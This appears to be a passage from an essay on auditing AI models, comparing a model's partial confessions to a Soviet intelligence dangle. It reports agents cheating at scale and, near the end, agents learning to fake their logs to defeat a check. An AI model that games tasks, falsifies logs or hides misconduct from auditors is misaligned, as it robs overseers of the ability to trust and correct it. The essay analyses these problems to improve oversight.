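Critics of the comparison can point out that nobody sent the model to mislead its auditors, whereas Zhomov's superiors knew the secret, chose what he could reveal and told him to hide the rest. A model may have no secret to protect. It may leave something out because it lacks the information or because it describes itself in generic terms. Its aims may also differ from one conversation to the next. Auditors who think of it as a dangle could repeat Angleton's mistake of treating every true admission as bait.

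The Hugging Face agents partly support this objection. They cheated on a large scale, but the investigators' searches found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. Unlike intelligence services, developers can also retrain a model without deciding whether it is loyal.

These are good reasons to distrust any check that depends on knowing a motive, especially weighing what the AI gave up by confessing. They matter much less for logs, random audits and predictions written down in advance, which can reveal gaps in an account regardless of what caused them.

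An honest but incomplete confession can mislead auditors as badly as a deceptive one. Orleans argues in the CIA's journal that the KGB used Zhomov to get the agency to stop looking for a traitor in its own ranks, not just to make it believe a story. Auditors who stop looking after 30 admissions will miss the remaining incidents whether the model hid them or forgot them. If the developer then retrains the model using only those 30, the developer still has to find out whether the other kinds of misconduct have stopped.

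The cause of an omission matters when auditors decide how far to trust the logs. A model that has merely forgotten something has no reason to tamper with its logs, but the ExploitGym agents spent days learning to fake theirs to defeat a check that existed only in their reasoning.
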